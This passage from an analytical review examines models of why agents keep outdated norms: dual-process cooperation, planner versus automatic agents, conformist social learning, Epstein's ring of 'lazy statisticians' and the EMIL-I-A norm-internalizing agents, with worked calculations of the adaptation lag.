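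The evidence from human behavior is also mixed. Bear and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 67 experiments in which deliberation reduced cooperation in social dilemmas but made no difference in games where cooperating could be in a player's own interest. Mosleh and Rand note that a later multi-lab replication raised doubts about whether time pressure makes people more cooperative in one-shot games. They add that 66% of the replication's participants under time pressure did not answer in time, and that a more recent study without this problem found the effect.

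Bear and colleagues also drop the assumption that deliberation is always right. If deliberating agents misjudge the game 10% of the time and 60% of games are repeated (*p* = 0.6), the most payoff that a dual-process cooperator should give up to deliberate falls from 0.40 to about 0.18. At the same error rate, when more than 75% of games are repeated, it should not deliberate even if deliberation takes no effort, because it loses 3 by mistakenly defecting in a repeated game but only 1 by needlessly cooperating in a one-shot game. For the same reason, selection can favour agents that ignore fairly reliable clues about which game they are in, even when the clues take no effort to use.

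The mix of games stays fixed in this model, so routine causes errors but no adaptation lag. But if *p* suddenly fell from 0.6 to 0.2, dual-process cooperators would still give up at most 0.4 in payoff to deliberate, although giving up as much as 0.8 would now be worthwhile. They do not learn during their lives, so their intuition and their reluctance to think would both stay out of date until selection replaced these agents.

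### Populations of planners and automatic agents

How much an agent gains by thinking can also depend on how many others think. In *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015) simulate agents that search for food. An automatic agent immediately eats all the food it finds. A planning agent eats some and stores the rest, which gives it more energy overall because each extra bite is worth less than the one before. But if both kinds of agent find the same food, the automatic one takes it because it is faster. Agents inherit a probability of planning from their parents, and those with more energy have more offspring. Larger populations favour automatic behaviour because agents compete for food more often, and richer environments favour it because agents have less need to save.

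In *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making*, Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues (2015) model this idea with planners, which always plan, and automatic agents, which never do. Let *x* now be the share of planners, *ρ* the basic probability of getting a unit of food in each period, and *β* the competitive advantage of automatic agents. An automatic agent gets food with probability *ρ*(1 + *βx*), and a planner with probability *ρ*(1 − *β*(1 − *x*)). Eating a quantity *z* in one period is worth *z*/(*a* + *z*), so the benefit of eating more falls off faster when *a* is smaller. Automatic agents eat each unit at once, while planners spread it evenly over the expected wait for the next one. At *a* = 0.15, a unit is worth 0.87 if eaten at once and a total of 4 if spread over ten periods.

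Planners take over when food is scarce and *β* is small, and automatic agents take over when food is plentiful and *β* is large. When food is plentiful and *β* is small, the two types coexist. With *a* = 0.15, *ρ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.25, for example, a lone planner gets 0.80 per period while the automatic agents around it get 0.70. But once nearly everyone plans, a planner gets 0.84 and an automatic agent gets 0.87.

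When food is scarce and *β* is large, the outcome depends on which type is common at the start. With *ρ* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.9, a lone planner gets 0.06 while the automatic agents around it get 0.09 because they are faster, so planning cannot spread. Here too a population can be stuck with automatic behavior, even though each agent would get 0.40 if everyone planned.

Planners may also change the environment in ways that make planning less useful. In one set of simulations by Tomlin and colleagues, populations that combined planning with surplus energy made their environment richer, as if by inventing new technology. As food became plentiful, saving it mattered less, so automatic agents spread. The environment then became poorer, planning regained its advantage, and the cycle restarted. The cycle occurred only when the environment started out moderately rich. In poorer environments the planners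 never had enough surplus to improve anything, and in richer ones planning never spread. In another set, planning made the population grow instead, which increased competition for food until automatic behaviour returned. The population then stabilised instead of continuing to cycle.

Toupo and colleagues find that cycles require a delay between a change in the number of planners and its effect on the environment. If more planners lead to a larger *β*, for example because the population becomes denser, cycles occur at *a* = 0.8 when *ρ* is between 0.1 and 0.52 and the delay is longer than about 104 units of time. If more planners lead to more food, cycles occur at *a* = 1.5 when *β* is between 0.249 and 0.4 and the delay is longer than about 446 units. (The paper prints *ρ* for this range, but it must mean *β*, since *ρ* varies in this version.) With shorter delays, the population settles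 at a stable mix of the two types. A long delay allows cycles because planners keep spreading after they have set off the change that will remove their advantage.

These agents look for food and have no norms to follow, so the results apply to norms only by analogy. The results do not depend on automatic behaviour being completely fixed, since planning still rose and fell in further simulations where Tomlin and colleagues let the automatic way of eating evolve from one generation to the next. They attribute this to planners adjusting within their lifetimes, while automatic behaviour adjusts only over generations. In a later model in the same line, from *Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control* (Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues, 2020), direct contact on a global scale can either favour or disfavour deliberate thinking.

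### Long calm and sudden change

Agents can also save effort by copying other people instead of working out what to do. Copying usually takes little effort and is accurate, but it fails if everyone copies and nobody checks whether the behaviour still works. Whitehead and Richerson (2009), in *The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse in realistically variable environments*, simulate a population in which *individual learners* find out for themselves what works and *social learners* copy others. Earlier mathematical models had predicted either a stable mix of the two types or agents that switch between individual and social learning as circumstances require.

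Whitehead and Richerson instead find that individual learning can disappear when the environment varies as *red noise*, meaning that most of the variation consists of slow, large swings. Suppose the climate in each year keeps 99% of the previous year's deviation from the average and adds a random shock with a standard deviation of one unit. Conditions then typically change by about one unit from one year to the next, but their standard deviation over many centuries is about seven units. In most years, an agent that copies its elders does nearly as well as one that learns for itself, without the effort of learning. Individual learners therefore dwindle during long calm periods. When a large swing comes, few or none of them may be left to discover what works under the new conditions, and the population may die out.

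This outcome is less likely if individual learning takes little effort, if the population is large, or if the environment varies more or less of its variation is concentrated in slow changes. It is also less likely if agents learn from their parents or do not copy the majority. Whitehead and Richerson find that once everyone is a social learner, extinction is likely unless agents prefer to copy successful individuals. Such agents copy anyone who happens to cope better after a change, whereas conformists keep copying the majority, which still behaves as it did before.

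Jones's *Conformists may kill civilizations* (2009), in *Nature News*, connected the model with the decline of the Maya in southern Mexico and the Norse settlements in Greenland. These cases are weak evidence for the model because other factors, such as deforestation and over-hunting, could also explain the collapse of past societies. To test the model, historians would need to find out whether people had stopped trying alternatives before conditions changed.

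A society may be able to tolerate widespread conformity if it is weak. Kandler and Laland (2013), in *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists in variable environments*, find that a large share of a population can rely on social learning even when the environment is highly unstable. In their model, strong conformity goes with few conformists and weak conformity with many. They also find that greater cultural diversity helps populations adapt in less stable environments, presumably because someone is more likely to be doing the right thing already.

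Whitehead and Richerson's result undermines two assumptions of the break-even calculation. The first is that the agent can recover from every loss, which makes any loss worth risking if changes are rare enough. A population that dies out cannot recover, however much effort it saved during the last calm period. The second is that the lag does not depend on how long conditions have been stable. If long calm removes the people who would have noticed a change, *L* grows with *T*. With *k* = 0.02 and *d* = 1, a lag that was always 3% of the preceding calm period would make routine worse than constant deliberation at every value of *T*.

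### How often and how predictably conditions change

The models differ in what they count as the saving and the loss, and in how conditions change.

| Model | What routine saves | What routine loses | How conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keramati and colleagues | Time in which the agent could earn other rewards | Rewards missed by relying on outdated values | Suddenly, after a period of training |
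| Bear and Rand | A cost of deliberating that varies by encounter | The cost of cooperating in one-shot games | From one encounter to the next, in fixed proportions |
| Tomlin and colleagues; Toupo and colleagues | Time, which helps the agent win contests for food | Energy, because the agent stores nothing | Through the agents' own effects on food and competition |
| Whitehead and Richerson | The cost of learning for oneself | Fitness, and possibly the whole population | Slowly, with rare large swings |

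Only Keramati and colleagues derive an individual agent's adaptation lag from how it decides when to think. In their model, an agent also gives up more reward by stopping to think when its average reward is higher, so it has more reason to rely on routine. This could lengthen the lag after a period of high reward, even if the agent has had no more practice than usual.

More frequent change generally makes routine less attractive. In the break-even calculation, it leaves fewer decisions over which to recover the loss. It should also keep the stored values of Keramati and colleagues' agent uncertain, so the agent keeps deliberating. But in Bear and Rand's model, a more varied mix of situations does not always lead to more thought. As the share of repeated games rises from zero, agents do not deliberate at all until it reaches about 30%. The most they will give up to deliberate then jumps to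 about 0.7 units of payoff, and falls steadily as repeated games become more common.

The predictability of changes can matter more than their frequency. If an agent knew when each change would come, it could deliberate only at those times and would have no lag. In the numerical example, routine would then do better than constant deliberation whenever conditions lasted for more than 10 decisions, compared with 2,510 when the lag is 50. A city that announces the date of a new traffic rule gives drivers this knowledge. Red noise is harder to handle because it is predictable from one year to the next but not over longer periods. Agents can rely on last year's behaviour for so long that they lose the ability to replace it.

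Some of the results occur even when conditions stay constant. Bear and Rand's intuitive defectors never deliberate even though the mix of games is fixed, and Toupo and colleagues' automatic agents can keep planners out of a poor environment that never changes. In both cases an agent would gain by thinking if enough others did, so making conditions more stable or predictable would not help.

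## Epstein's simulation of conformity without thought

Keramati and colleagues' agent decides whether to think by consulting its own record of rewards, whereas Epstein's agents look at their neighbours and never consider rewards. The six runs in Epstein's 1999 working paper, published in *Computational Economics* in 2001, offer a test of whether such agents are also slow to drop an obsolete norm.

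### The algorithm

The simulation has 190 agents, each with a fixed place on a ring. Each agent follows one of two norms, L (drive on the left) or R (drive on the right). Nobody punishes an agent for deviating.

Each agent also has a *sampling radius*, *r*, which is the number of agents it consults on each side. An agent with a radius of 5 consults five to its left and five to its right. Epstein uses the radius to represent thinking. In earlier models of this type, such as Young's, every agent had the same fixed sample size.

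When the program picks an agent, the agent updates its radius and then its norm:

1. It works out *F*(*r*), the share of agents within its radius that follow R, and *F*(*r* + 1), the share within a radius one place larger.
2. If the two shares differ by more than 0.05, it increases its radius by one.
3. If they do not, it works out *F*(*r* − 1). If this is also within 0.05 of *F*(*r*), it reduces its radius by one, down to a minimum of 1. Otherwise it keeps its radius.
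4. It adopts the norm that the majority within its updated radius follow.

Epstein calls these agents "lazy statisticians". They trust a larger sample more than a smaller one, but don't use it if the smaller one gives the same result. His footnote on the tolerance omits the absolute-value signs, so as written, agents would notice a rising share of R but not a falling one. He presumably means a difference in either direction. He does not specify what an agent does when its sample is evenly split, so the calculations below assume that it keeps its current norm.

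Epstein also adds *noise*, the probability that an agent chooses L or R at random instead of matching the majority. In each cycle, the program picks an agent at random 190 times and can pick the same agent more than once. So an agent updates once per cycle on average, but about 37% of agents do not update in a given cycle.

### One update by hand

Suppose an agent with a radius of 1 follows L, as does everyone near it except one R-follower two places away. Its two nearest neighbours both follow L, so *F*(1) = 0. One of the four agents within two places follows R, so *F*(2) = 0.25. The difference exceeds 0.05, so the agent increases its radius to 2. It then counts three L-followers and one R-follower, and keeps following L.

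If the R-follower is still there at the agent's next update, *F*(3) is 1/6, or about 0.17, and the agent increases its radius to 3. It stops there because *F*(4) is 0.125, which is within 0.05 of *F*(3), while *F*(2) is not. The agent now consults six neighbours instead of two but behaves as it did before.

The R-follower will probably switch to L soon, because both of its neighbours follow L. Without noise, it switches at its next update. The first agent's radius then shrinks back to 1 over two more updates.

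An agent's past attention can determine whether it notices a different norm nearby. Suppose everyone three or more places to an agent's right follows R, and everyone else nearby follows L. If the agent's radius is 1, it looks only two places in each direction, finds no R-followers, and keeps its radius at 1. If its radius is 10, it reduces the radius to 4 and stops, because going down to 3 would change the share of R-followers it sees from 25% to 17%. It therefore continues to see R-followers.

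This is the closest the model comes to an adaptation lag caused by thoughtlessness. But the inattentive agent loses nothing as long as it deals only with its nearest neighbours, because they still follow L and it does best by matching them.

### The six runs

In the first run, everyone starts on L, there is no noise, and the initial radii are random numbers between 1 and 50. Each agent finds the same share of L at every distance, so all the radii shrink to 1. An agent that starts at 50 needs 49 updates to reach 1, which take about 49 cycles on average.

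The second run starts with random norms and again has no noise. The ring soon settles into alternating stretches of L and R. Agents deep inside a stretch end up with a radius of 1, while those near a border keep larger radii. The tolerance limits how far from a border an agent can be and still keep a larger radius. A single R-follower ten places away makes up exactly 5% of a sample of 20, which is too small a difference to stop an agent's radius from shrinking.

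Epstein designed the third run to show that people can follow a new norm as thoughtlessly as the one it replaced. He observes that people in the 1960s smoked in aeroplanes and restaurants without much thought, and that today they refrain just as automatically. He extends the point to racial segregation at lunch counters and on buses, and to beliefs about the physical world. Most Americans would say the earth is round, but he doubts they could defend this any better than a 14th-century European could have defended a flat earth.

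The run begins like the second one, and the ring settles into stretches of L and R. At cycle 130, Epstein raises the noise to its maximum of 1.0, so that every agent picks its norm at random whenever it updates. After ten cycles he turns the noise off again. The ring settles into an entirely new pattern, in which some agents have switched from L to R and others from R to L, and they follow their new norm without thinking, as they did the old one.

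The run supports Epstein's point about what happens after a norm has changed, but it shows little about how people abandon an old norm. The chance that a given agent never updates during the ten noisy cycles is about 1 in 20,000, so the shock almost certainly erases the old pattern completely. The noise removes the old norm without the agents having to notice anything wrong with it, and the new pattern is no better than the old one.

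One could test whether thoughtlessness delays change by repeating the run with weaker shocks and comparing Epstein's agents with agents whose radius is fixed at, say, 10. Epstein does not report this comparison, but if the old pattern survived stronger shocks in his population than in the fixed-radius one, the shrinking radii of his agents would be a likely cause.

The fourth and fifth runs start from the same random norms as the second but have constant noise of 0.15 and 0.30. Since a random pick matches the agent's current norm half the time, agents deviate in about 7.5% and 15% of updates. Agents still think most at the borders. In the fourth run, an island of one norm appears inside a stretch of the other around cycle 500 and vanishes about 150 cycles later. The fifth run has a more intricate pattern, with an island of each norm. Epstein describes these islands as *punctuated equilibria*,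 long stable periods that begin and end abruptly. In these runs, a norm can collapse locally even though nothing has made it obsolete.

In the sixth run the noise stays at 1.0 throughout. Agents do not search as widely as possible, even though their world is completely random. Epstein doesn't explain why, but the radius rule suggests an answer. If about half of an agent's sample follows R, adding two neighbours who both follow the same norm changes the share by about 0.5/(*r* + 1). At a radius of 9 this is only 0.05, so the agent usually stops expanding its search by then. About half the time the two new neighbours follow different norms, which barely changes the share and often leads the agent to shrink its radius.

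An agent in this model stops searching when a larger sample would look the same, even if the sample doesn't indicate which norm to follow. A ring where everyone agrees looks the same at every distance, and a random ring looks roughly the same at every distance too. Epstein leaves open how much randomness would produce the most search.

Epstein used a single random seed for all six runs, so the timing and size of the islands could be accidental. The shrinking radii in the first run follow from the rules, so they would occur with any seed.

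### Why no norm in the model becomes obsolete

Two agents that follow the same norm get 1 each, whether the norm is L or R, and two agents that follow different norms get 0. Neither norm is ever better, so no run can measure what agents lose by keeping the wrong one. The model doesn't measure the benefit of thoughtlessness either, because looking at more neighbours doesn't reduce an agent's payoff. An agent with a radius of 25 looks at 52 neighbours to decide whether to expand its search, while an agent with a radius of 1 looks at four.

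"Thinking" also has a narrow meaning here. An agent with a large radius counts more neighbours, but it doesn't compare what the two norms would yield, which an agent complying deliberately would do. If L became worthless, an agent with a radius of 50 would be no more likely to notice than one with a radius of 1.

Epstein acknowledges in a footnote that matching the majority is equivalent to making the best reply only when the payoffs are symmetric. When they are unequal, the difference is easy to work out.

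### A better norm on the ring

Suppose two R-followers now get 1.5 each, two L-followers still get 1, and a mismatch still gives 0. If a share *q* of an agent's sample follows R, the agent can expect 1.5*q* from R and 1 − *q* from L, as in the earlier example at *c* = 1. An agent that makes the best reply therefore switches to R once more than 40% of its sample follows it, while Epstein's agents switch only once a majority does. With a radius of 5, an agent has ten neighbours, so the best-replying agent needs five R-followers among them and Epstein's agent needs six.

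If everyone on the ring follows L, lock-in keeps both agents on L, however many neighbours they consult.

The two rules lead to different outcomes when the ring already has long stretches of both norms, as in Epstein's second run. An L-follower at a border has R-followers on one side and L-followers on the other, so *q* is 0.5. If it makes the best reply, it compares 0.75 with 0.5 and switches to R, which puts the next L-follower at the border. Each border moves by about one agent per cycle, so a stretch of 20 L-followers, shrinking from both ends, disappears in about ten cycles. Epstein's agents see an even split and keep L indefinitely, although any L-follower at the border would gain by switching alone, so the delay here does come from how the agents decide.

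Consulting more neighbours can make an agent slower to adopt the better norm. Suppose one agent deviates to R on a ring where everyone else follows L and has a radius of 1. If its neighbours make the best reply and never change their radius, each sees one R-follower and one L-follower, and switches to R. If they also use Epstein's radius rule, each finds that the share of R falls from 50% at a radius of 1 to 25% at a radius of 2, so it increases its radius. It then expects 0.375 from R and 0.75 from L, and stays with L. The deviator then returns to L at its own next update.

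Two adjacent deviators have a better chance of spreading R. An agent next to them finds that 50% of its neighbours follow R at both distances, so it keeps its radius of 1 and switches to R if it updates before either deviator does. If one of the deviators updates first, it finds only one other R-follower among four neighbours and goes back to L. The pair is therefore about as likely to grow as to shrink at the first relevant update. With noise of 0.15, about 14 agents on a ring of L-followers would be following R at any time, including roughly one adjacent pair, so a better norm would get frequent chances to spread. If agents matched the majority instead, R's higher payoff would give it no advantage.

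Small samples can also help a better norm spread in a large, well-mixed population. Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, study agents that make the best reply to a random sample of opponents. They show that, under a condition on the sample sizes, the population reaches the selected convention quickly, without the long waits seen in models that rely on chance deviations.

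The payoffs of 1.5 and 1 show how this can happen. An agent that samples two others chooses R if at least one of them follows it. When 5% of the population follows R, the probability of this is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, so R's share rises. It also rises from any other starting share above zero. With samples of four, an agent needs to find at least two R-followers, and R spreads only if it starts above about 23%. If agents know the behaviour of the whole population, R must start above 40% to spread.

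An agent that pays little attention to others doesn't necessarily delay a change in norms, provided that it compares payoffs. In Epstein's model, the agents' failure to compare payoffs would keep an obsolete norm in place, although their small samples are the most noticeable feature.

### Other layouts and people on a circle

Nobody seems to have published a version of Epstein's model with unequal or changing payoffs. Nisar released two computer versions in 2014. *Thoughtless conformity and spread of norms in an artificial society* reimplements the original. The other version places 1,089 agents on a 33 × 33 grid with wrap-around edges to test whether thoughtlessness depends on arranging agents in a ring. Its agents follow Epstein's updating rules, except that they look in all directions.

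Unless the modeller adjusts the tolerance of 0.05, agents on a grid could be less alert to a dissenter than agents on a ring. If a radius of 2 on the grid includes all 24 surrounding cells, one R-follower two cells away makes up only 4% of the sample, so an agent with a radius of 1 would ignore it. On the ring, the same dissenter makes up 25% of the sample and prompts the agent to look further.

Payoffs change in the grid simulations of De and colleagues, but the agents never adjust how many neighbours they consult, so these simulations do not test Epstein's idea either.

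Experiments have studied how people on a circle choose between conventions with unequal payoffs. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), participants repeatedly played a three-player game in which one convention paid more and another was safer. Fixed groups quickly settled on the better-paying convention, while people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the safer one. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* found that neighbourhood size did not affect long-run choices on a circle.

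This second finding may not mean that sample size matters less to people than to simulated agents, because the neighbourhood in the experiment determined whom people played with, not just whom they observed. The better-paying convention in the experiment was also riskier, whereas R in the example above is both better-paying and safer.

Elsenbroich and Xenitidou (2012), in *Three kinds of normative behaviour*, criticise norm simulations in general for covering only obedience and conformity, when social psychologists also distinguish compliance. They attribute this gap to modellers focusing too much on what agents do and too little on what agents know. The criticism applies to Epstein's ring, where an agent knows how many of its neighbours follow L but not why, so it cannot distinguish a norm they would defend from one they would gladly drop.

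## Simulated agents that internalize and drop norms

EMIL-I-A, a simulated agent designed by Andrighetto and colleagues, gathers some of the information that Epstein's agents lack. Besides counting how many neighbours follow a norm, it registers whether anyone punishes violators and whether people mention the norm. It uses these cues to estimate the norm's salience. Its designers described a first version in 2010 and a revised one in 2015, and tested both in simulations where conditions change. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte also tested the agent in unpredictable scenarios in *The Role of Norm Internalizers in Mixed Populations* (2013).

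### How the agent estimates salience

Salience ranges from 0 to 1. In the 2015 version, it starts at 0.5 when an agent first recognizes a norm. At every step, the agent multiplies what it has seen by the weights below, sums the products, scales the total and adds the result to its previous salience estimate.

| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself follows the norm | +0.99 |
| The agent itself breaks the norm | −0.99 |
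| A neighbour follows the norm | +0.33 |
| A neighbour breaks the norm and nobody punishes it | −0.66 |
| Someone punishes a violation without comment | +0.33 |
| Someone punishes a violation and explains that it broke a norm | +0.99 |
| Someone states the norm | +0.99 |

The designers adapted these weights from research on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues. They gave the largest weights to cues suggesting that people care about the norm itself. A fine without comment may only mean that the punisher is protecting his own interests, so it has a lower weight than a fine with a reproach.

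Villatoro Segura (2011), in *Social Norms for Self-Policing Multi-agent Systems and Virtual Societies*, reports that the agents responded to punishment and reproach much as people did in laboratory experiments. This gives some support to the higher weight for reproaches, but little evidence about the weight on an agent's own compliance, which matters more for the adaptation lag.

### The gap between adopting a norm and dropping it

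In the 2015 version, an agent internalizes a norm once the norm's salience has reached 1 and the agent has made the same decision about it at least ten times in a row. It drops the norm only when salience has fallen to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation has a higher salience. Between those values, the agent keeps deciding the way it already does, so one that has internalized the norm complies by routine even at a salience of 0.1, while one that hasn't still deliberates at 0.9.

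The designers set the two thresholds far apart so that agents would not keep adopting and dropping two norms of similar salience. Suppose salience falls by 0.01 per step while an agent's neighbours break a norm and rises at the same rate while they follow it. If the neighbours alternate between breaking it for 40 steps and following it for 40, salience moves between 1 and 0.6. An agent with a single threshold at 0.8 would drop the norm and adopt it again in every cycle, but EMIL-I-A keeps it throughout. If the neighbours then abandon the norm for good, the single-threshold agent drops it after about 20 steps, while EMIL-I-A takes 100 because of the same gap between its thresholds.

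The lag doesn't grow with the length of the preceding stable period. Salience cannot exceed 1, so it starts falling from the same point whether the agent has followed the norm for 10,000 steps or has only just internalized it. In the break-even calculation, *L* therefore stays constant as *T* increases. This is an advantage over the agent of Keramati and colleagues, which becomes less likely to deliberate the more it practises.

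Requiring a rival norm before an agent can drop an old one can also cause delay, because some obsolete norms need no replacement. A custom of wearing a hat in the street can end without a new norm of going bareheaded. Under the rule as the designers state it, an agent would keep wearing its hat even at a salience of 0. The 2010 version has no such requirement, and the designers sometimes describe low salience as enough for dropping a norm in the later version too.

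### Who has to break the norm first

An agent that follows a norm by routine adds to its own evidence that the norm matters. Its compliance no longer reflects any judgement about the norm but counts three times as much as a neighbour's. Other agents must therefore break the norm before its salience can fall, and the number required depends on the weights.

Suppose an agent has *n* neighbours, *v* of whom break the norm without punishment while the rest follow it. In the 2010 version, every neighbour counts separately, so the total for an agent that complies is

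0.99 + 0.33(*n* − *v*) − 0.66*v*.

This is negative only if *v* is greater than *n*/3 + 1. The table shows the result for an agent with six neighbours, assuming salience falls by 0.01 per step when all six break the norm.

| Neighbours who break the norm | Total | Steps until salience falls from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Never |
| 4 | −0.99 | 300 |
| 5 | −1.98 | 150 |
| 6 | −2.97 | 100 |

In a group of 100 where everyone observes everyone else, at least 35 agents must break the norm.

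The 2015 version defines each observed cue as a share of neighbours, which makes an agent's own behaviour far more influential. If every neighbour breaks the norm without punishment, they contribute a total of −0.66, while the agent's own compliance contributes 0.99, so salience would never fall for an agent that complied at every step. The agents in the 2015 simulations did drop norms, so the program presumably counts neighbours individually or leaves out an agent's own compliance when the agent has nothing to decide.

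Punishment makes the first deviations even less effective. A violation that nobody punishes lowers salience by 0.66 before scaling, but one that draws a reproach raises it by 0.99. If onlookers reproach more than 40% of violations, each violation raises salience on average. If they punish without reproaching, the threshold is two thirds. EMIL-I-A is most likely to reproach a violator when salience is high, so the first few dissenters may strengthen an obsolete norm. In Noblit and Hadfield's model, a lone dissenter is worse off for dissenting, and here her dissent can also convince others that the norm is still in force.

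Andrighetto and colleagues acknowledge that the dissenters must be agents that have not internalized the norm, and they distinguish two kinds. *Strategic* agents know nothing about norms and repeat whatever has worked best. *Normative* agents know the norm but deliberate each time about the risk of punishment. Without enough strategic or normative agents, internalizers do not return to deliberation when they should, so Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that a population of only internalizers would not perform best.

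Random behaviour would hardly help. In the 2010 simulations, agents with norms choose at random 0.5% of the time. A hundred such agents would produce about one accidental violation every four steps, but they need 35 violations in the same step.

### When punishment stops

The 2010 simulations use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by defecting. The norm is to cooperate. Each population has 100 agents, including ten educators that know the norm from the start and spread it through messages. The other 90 are internalizers and strategic agents in varying proportions.

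In one experiment, agents could punish defectors only until step 600. Internalizers took about 600 steps to internalize the norm, so punishment ended at about the time they stopped deliberating about it. The strategic agents soon began to defect. As unpunished defections accumulated, the norm's salience fell and the internalizers eventually deliberated again. The more internalizers a population had, the longer the internalizers kept the norm and the longer cooperation lasted. Andrighetto and colleagues found the same pattern when punishment declined gradually.

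They count this persistence as a success and write that salience gives agents "a sort of inertia". That is fair for this game, because cooperation remains better for the group after punishment ends, so the norm isn't obsolete. But salience doesn't measure whether a norm is useful, so the same inertia would also preserve an obsolete one. The experiment is therefore evidence that the adaptation lag increases with the share of internalizers. It cannot separate the effect of adding internalizers from the effect of removing strategic agents that would have defected, because each additional internalizer replaces one.

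### Two norms for sharing a service

The 2015 simulations come closer to testing an obsolete norm. They model a market in which 50 agents provide each other with services such as data storage or computing time. Each run lasts 20,000 steps, and the results are averages of 25 runs. The agents form a *scale-free network*, in which a few agents have many neighbours and most have few. Each agent can ask any other for a service but observes only its neighbours.

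A provider can serve a limited number of clients well, and quality falls as more join. It can follow a norm of sharing whenever someone asks, or a norm of sharing only while it can still guarantee high quality. Which norm works better depends on the providers' capacity and on how much quality the clients want. If capacity is unlimited, agents can always share without lowering quality. If a provider can serve only three clients well and clients insist on quality, it should turn the fourth away.

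A change in payoffs can affect these agents through complaints. A client that gets poor service may punish or reproach the provider, and a reproach raises the salience of the norm the provider broke. Epstein's agents have no such mechanism. The mechanism works only if dissatisfied clients invoke the right norm, and a complaint in favour of high quality does not by itself lower the salience of the norm of always sharing.

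In the treatment with gradual change, capacity was unlimited for the first 2,000 steps and then declined steadily from 20 clients to one. Clients wanted high quality throughout. Agents kept the norm of always sharing until after step 8,000, when they slowly began to drop it and adopt the stricter one.

Always sharing does no harm while providers can serve everyone who asks, so not all of those 6,000 steps are adaptation lag. If capacity declined evenly until the end of the run, a provider could still serve about 14 clients at step 8,000. The designers do not report when clients first received poor service, so it's unclear whether the agents reacted late or just in time.

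The other treatment had three abrupt changes:

1. At step 2,000, capacity fell from unlimited to three clients while clients still wanted high quality. Agents switched from always sharing to sharing only at high quality.
2. At step 5,000, clients became satisfied with low quality, and agents returned to always sharing.
3. At step 15,000, clients wanted high quality again, and agents went back to the stricter norm.

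The designers plot how many agents hold each norm over time and conclude that a population of internalizers adapts flexibly to sudden changes, but they do not calculate a lag. The agents switched norms after step 2,000 and before the next change, so the lag was less than 3,000 steps. This is a loose limit, because agents with a lag of 3,000 steps would have followed the obsolete norm until it became useful again.

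It is also unclear how many decisions an agent makes in 3,000 steps. New services appear about once every ten steps, and each time a tenth of the agents receive a task that requires one, so each agent gets such a task about every 100 steps. If it receives requests about as often, it has only about 30 opportunities to share within the limit, although clients who try several providers would increase this number. The limit may therefore allow fewer decisions than it seems to.

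The designers note that, after a change, agents go through "a certain number of unsuccessful transactions" before they manage the new situation. The lag causes these failures, but the designers do not count them separately.

### Why the new norm can keep the old one alive

In one treatment, agents had trouble adopting the right norm even though conditions never changed. Providers could serve three clients well and clients wanted high quality from the start, so sharing only at high quality was correct throughout. Yet the agents that internalized this norm generally remained a minority. The designers explain that when a provider with spare capacity shares, it follows both this norm and the norm of always sharing, so onlookers count its action in favour of both.

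Traffic has the same problem. A driver who treats a red light as a four-way stop still halts before moving on, and someone who sees only the halt will take it as evidence that drivers obey the light. The designers propose to test EMIL-I-A with norms that do not overlap in this way, which should make its adaptation easier to measure.

In other respects the test is easier than most real changes. Every agent in these treatments knew both norms from the start and gave each a salience of 0.9, so the agents only had to choose between familiar norms, not discover a new one. A separate experiment varied how many agents knew the norms at the beginning. When none did, the population never recognized either norm. When 10% did, the norms spread, and after about step 5,000 the initial number no longer made a difference. A replacement for an obsolete norm may therefore need some initial advocates, though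 only a few.

The agents can also adapt locally. The designers placed 60 of them on a ring, each with six neighbours, and gave opposite quarters of the ring the same conditions. Agents with unlimited capacity and undemanding clients internalized the norm of always sharing, while agents in the other quarters internalized the stricter norm. An outdated norm can disappear from part of a population without a majority of the whole population against it, as long as enough neighbours have changed their behaviour.

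All agents see their neighbours' behaviour without error, so they cannot show the failure to notice that Martens and Fox observed in drivers. People may also be more reluctant than EMIL-I-A to let go of a norm. Andrighetto and colleagues expect people to hold on to internalized goals more firmly the more effort they have put into them, and to dismiss information that contradicts their beliefs. They consider disadvantages of internalization, such as the time it takes and how badly it might handle conflicting norms, but not that it might preserve an obsolete norm. EMIL-I-A has neither form of reluctance, so its lag may well be shorter than a person's.

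### The missing comparison

The designers mixed EMIL-I-A with self-interested learners in the treatment with abrupt changes, to show that internalizers do better than agents without norms. They varied the number of each in steps of ten, from no internalizers to 50. The percentage of successful transactions, in which a client received the quality it asked for, rose in proportion to the number of internalizers.

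This result mainly shows that internalizers share more. A provider cannot look for services while it serves a client, so the self-interested learners ask for services but avoid providing them. They share only when the risk of punishment is high enough, and they never punish anyone themselves. They also choose a random action 25% of the time. A population with more internalizers would complete more transactions even if those internalizers adapted slowly, because more agents would be willing to share.

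Comparing EMIL-I-A with the same agent without internalization would isolate the effect of routine. The second agent would still know both norms, track their salience and punish violators, but it would deliberate every time. If it completed more transactions than EMIL-I-A just after a change and as many in calm periods, the difference would measure how many transactions EMIL-I-A loses by following norms routinely. The designers do not report such a test.

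The normative agents of 2010 come closest. They cooperated while they thought the probability of punishment was above 30% and defected when it fell below that. They therefore responded to the end of punishment sooner than internalizers did, which reduced cooperation. If the norm had been obsolete, responding sooner might have been better.

But deliberation has a narrow meaning in this model too. A normative agent considers whether it will be punished for breaking the norm, but not whether the norm still benefits anyone. If others kept punishing violations of an obsolete norm, the agent would keep complying for as long as an internalizer would. Punishment would then cause the delay, and switching off internalization would not shorten it.

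### Whether the agents save any thought

Villatoro Segura's thesis claims that internalization reduces agents' computation "without sacrificing adaptation skills". In 2015, however, the designers wrote that their experiments do not allow them to claim that internalization saves calculation or execution time, although they believe it does. They did not report running times or numbers of operations.

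The simulated agents may not save much effort by internalizing a norm. Before it internalizes a norm, an agent decides by comparing the probability of punishment with its tolerance for risk. Afterwards it skips this comparison, but it still updates the norm's salience at every step from everything its neighbours do, even if it makes a decision only once in 100 steps. The program may therefore use more computation for monitoring than it saves on deciding. The balance could be different for people, since noticing what others do often takes little effort and weighing a difficult choice can take a lot.

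The break-even calculation can include this effort. If monitoring costs *m* per decision once the norm has become routine, routine is worthwhile when

(*k* − *m*)(*T* − *n*) > *dL*.

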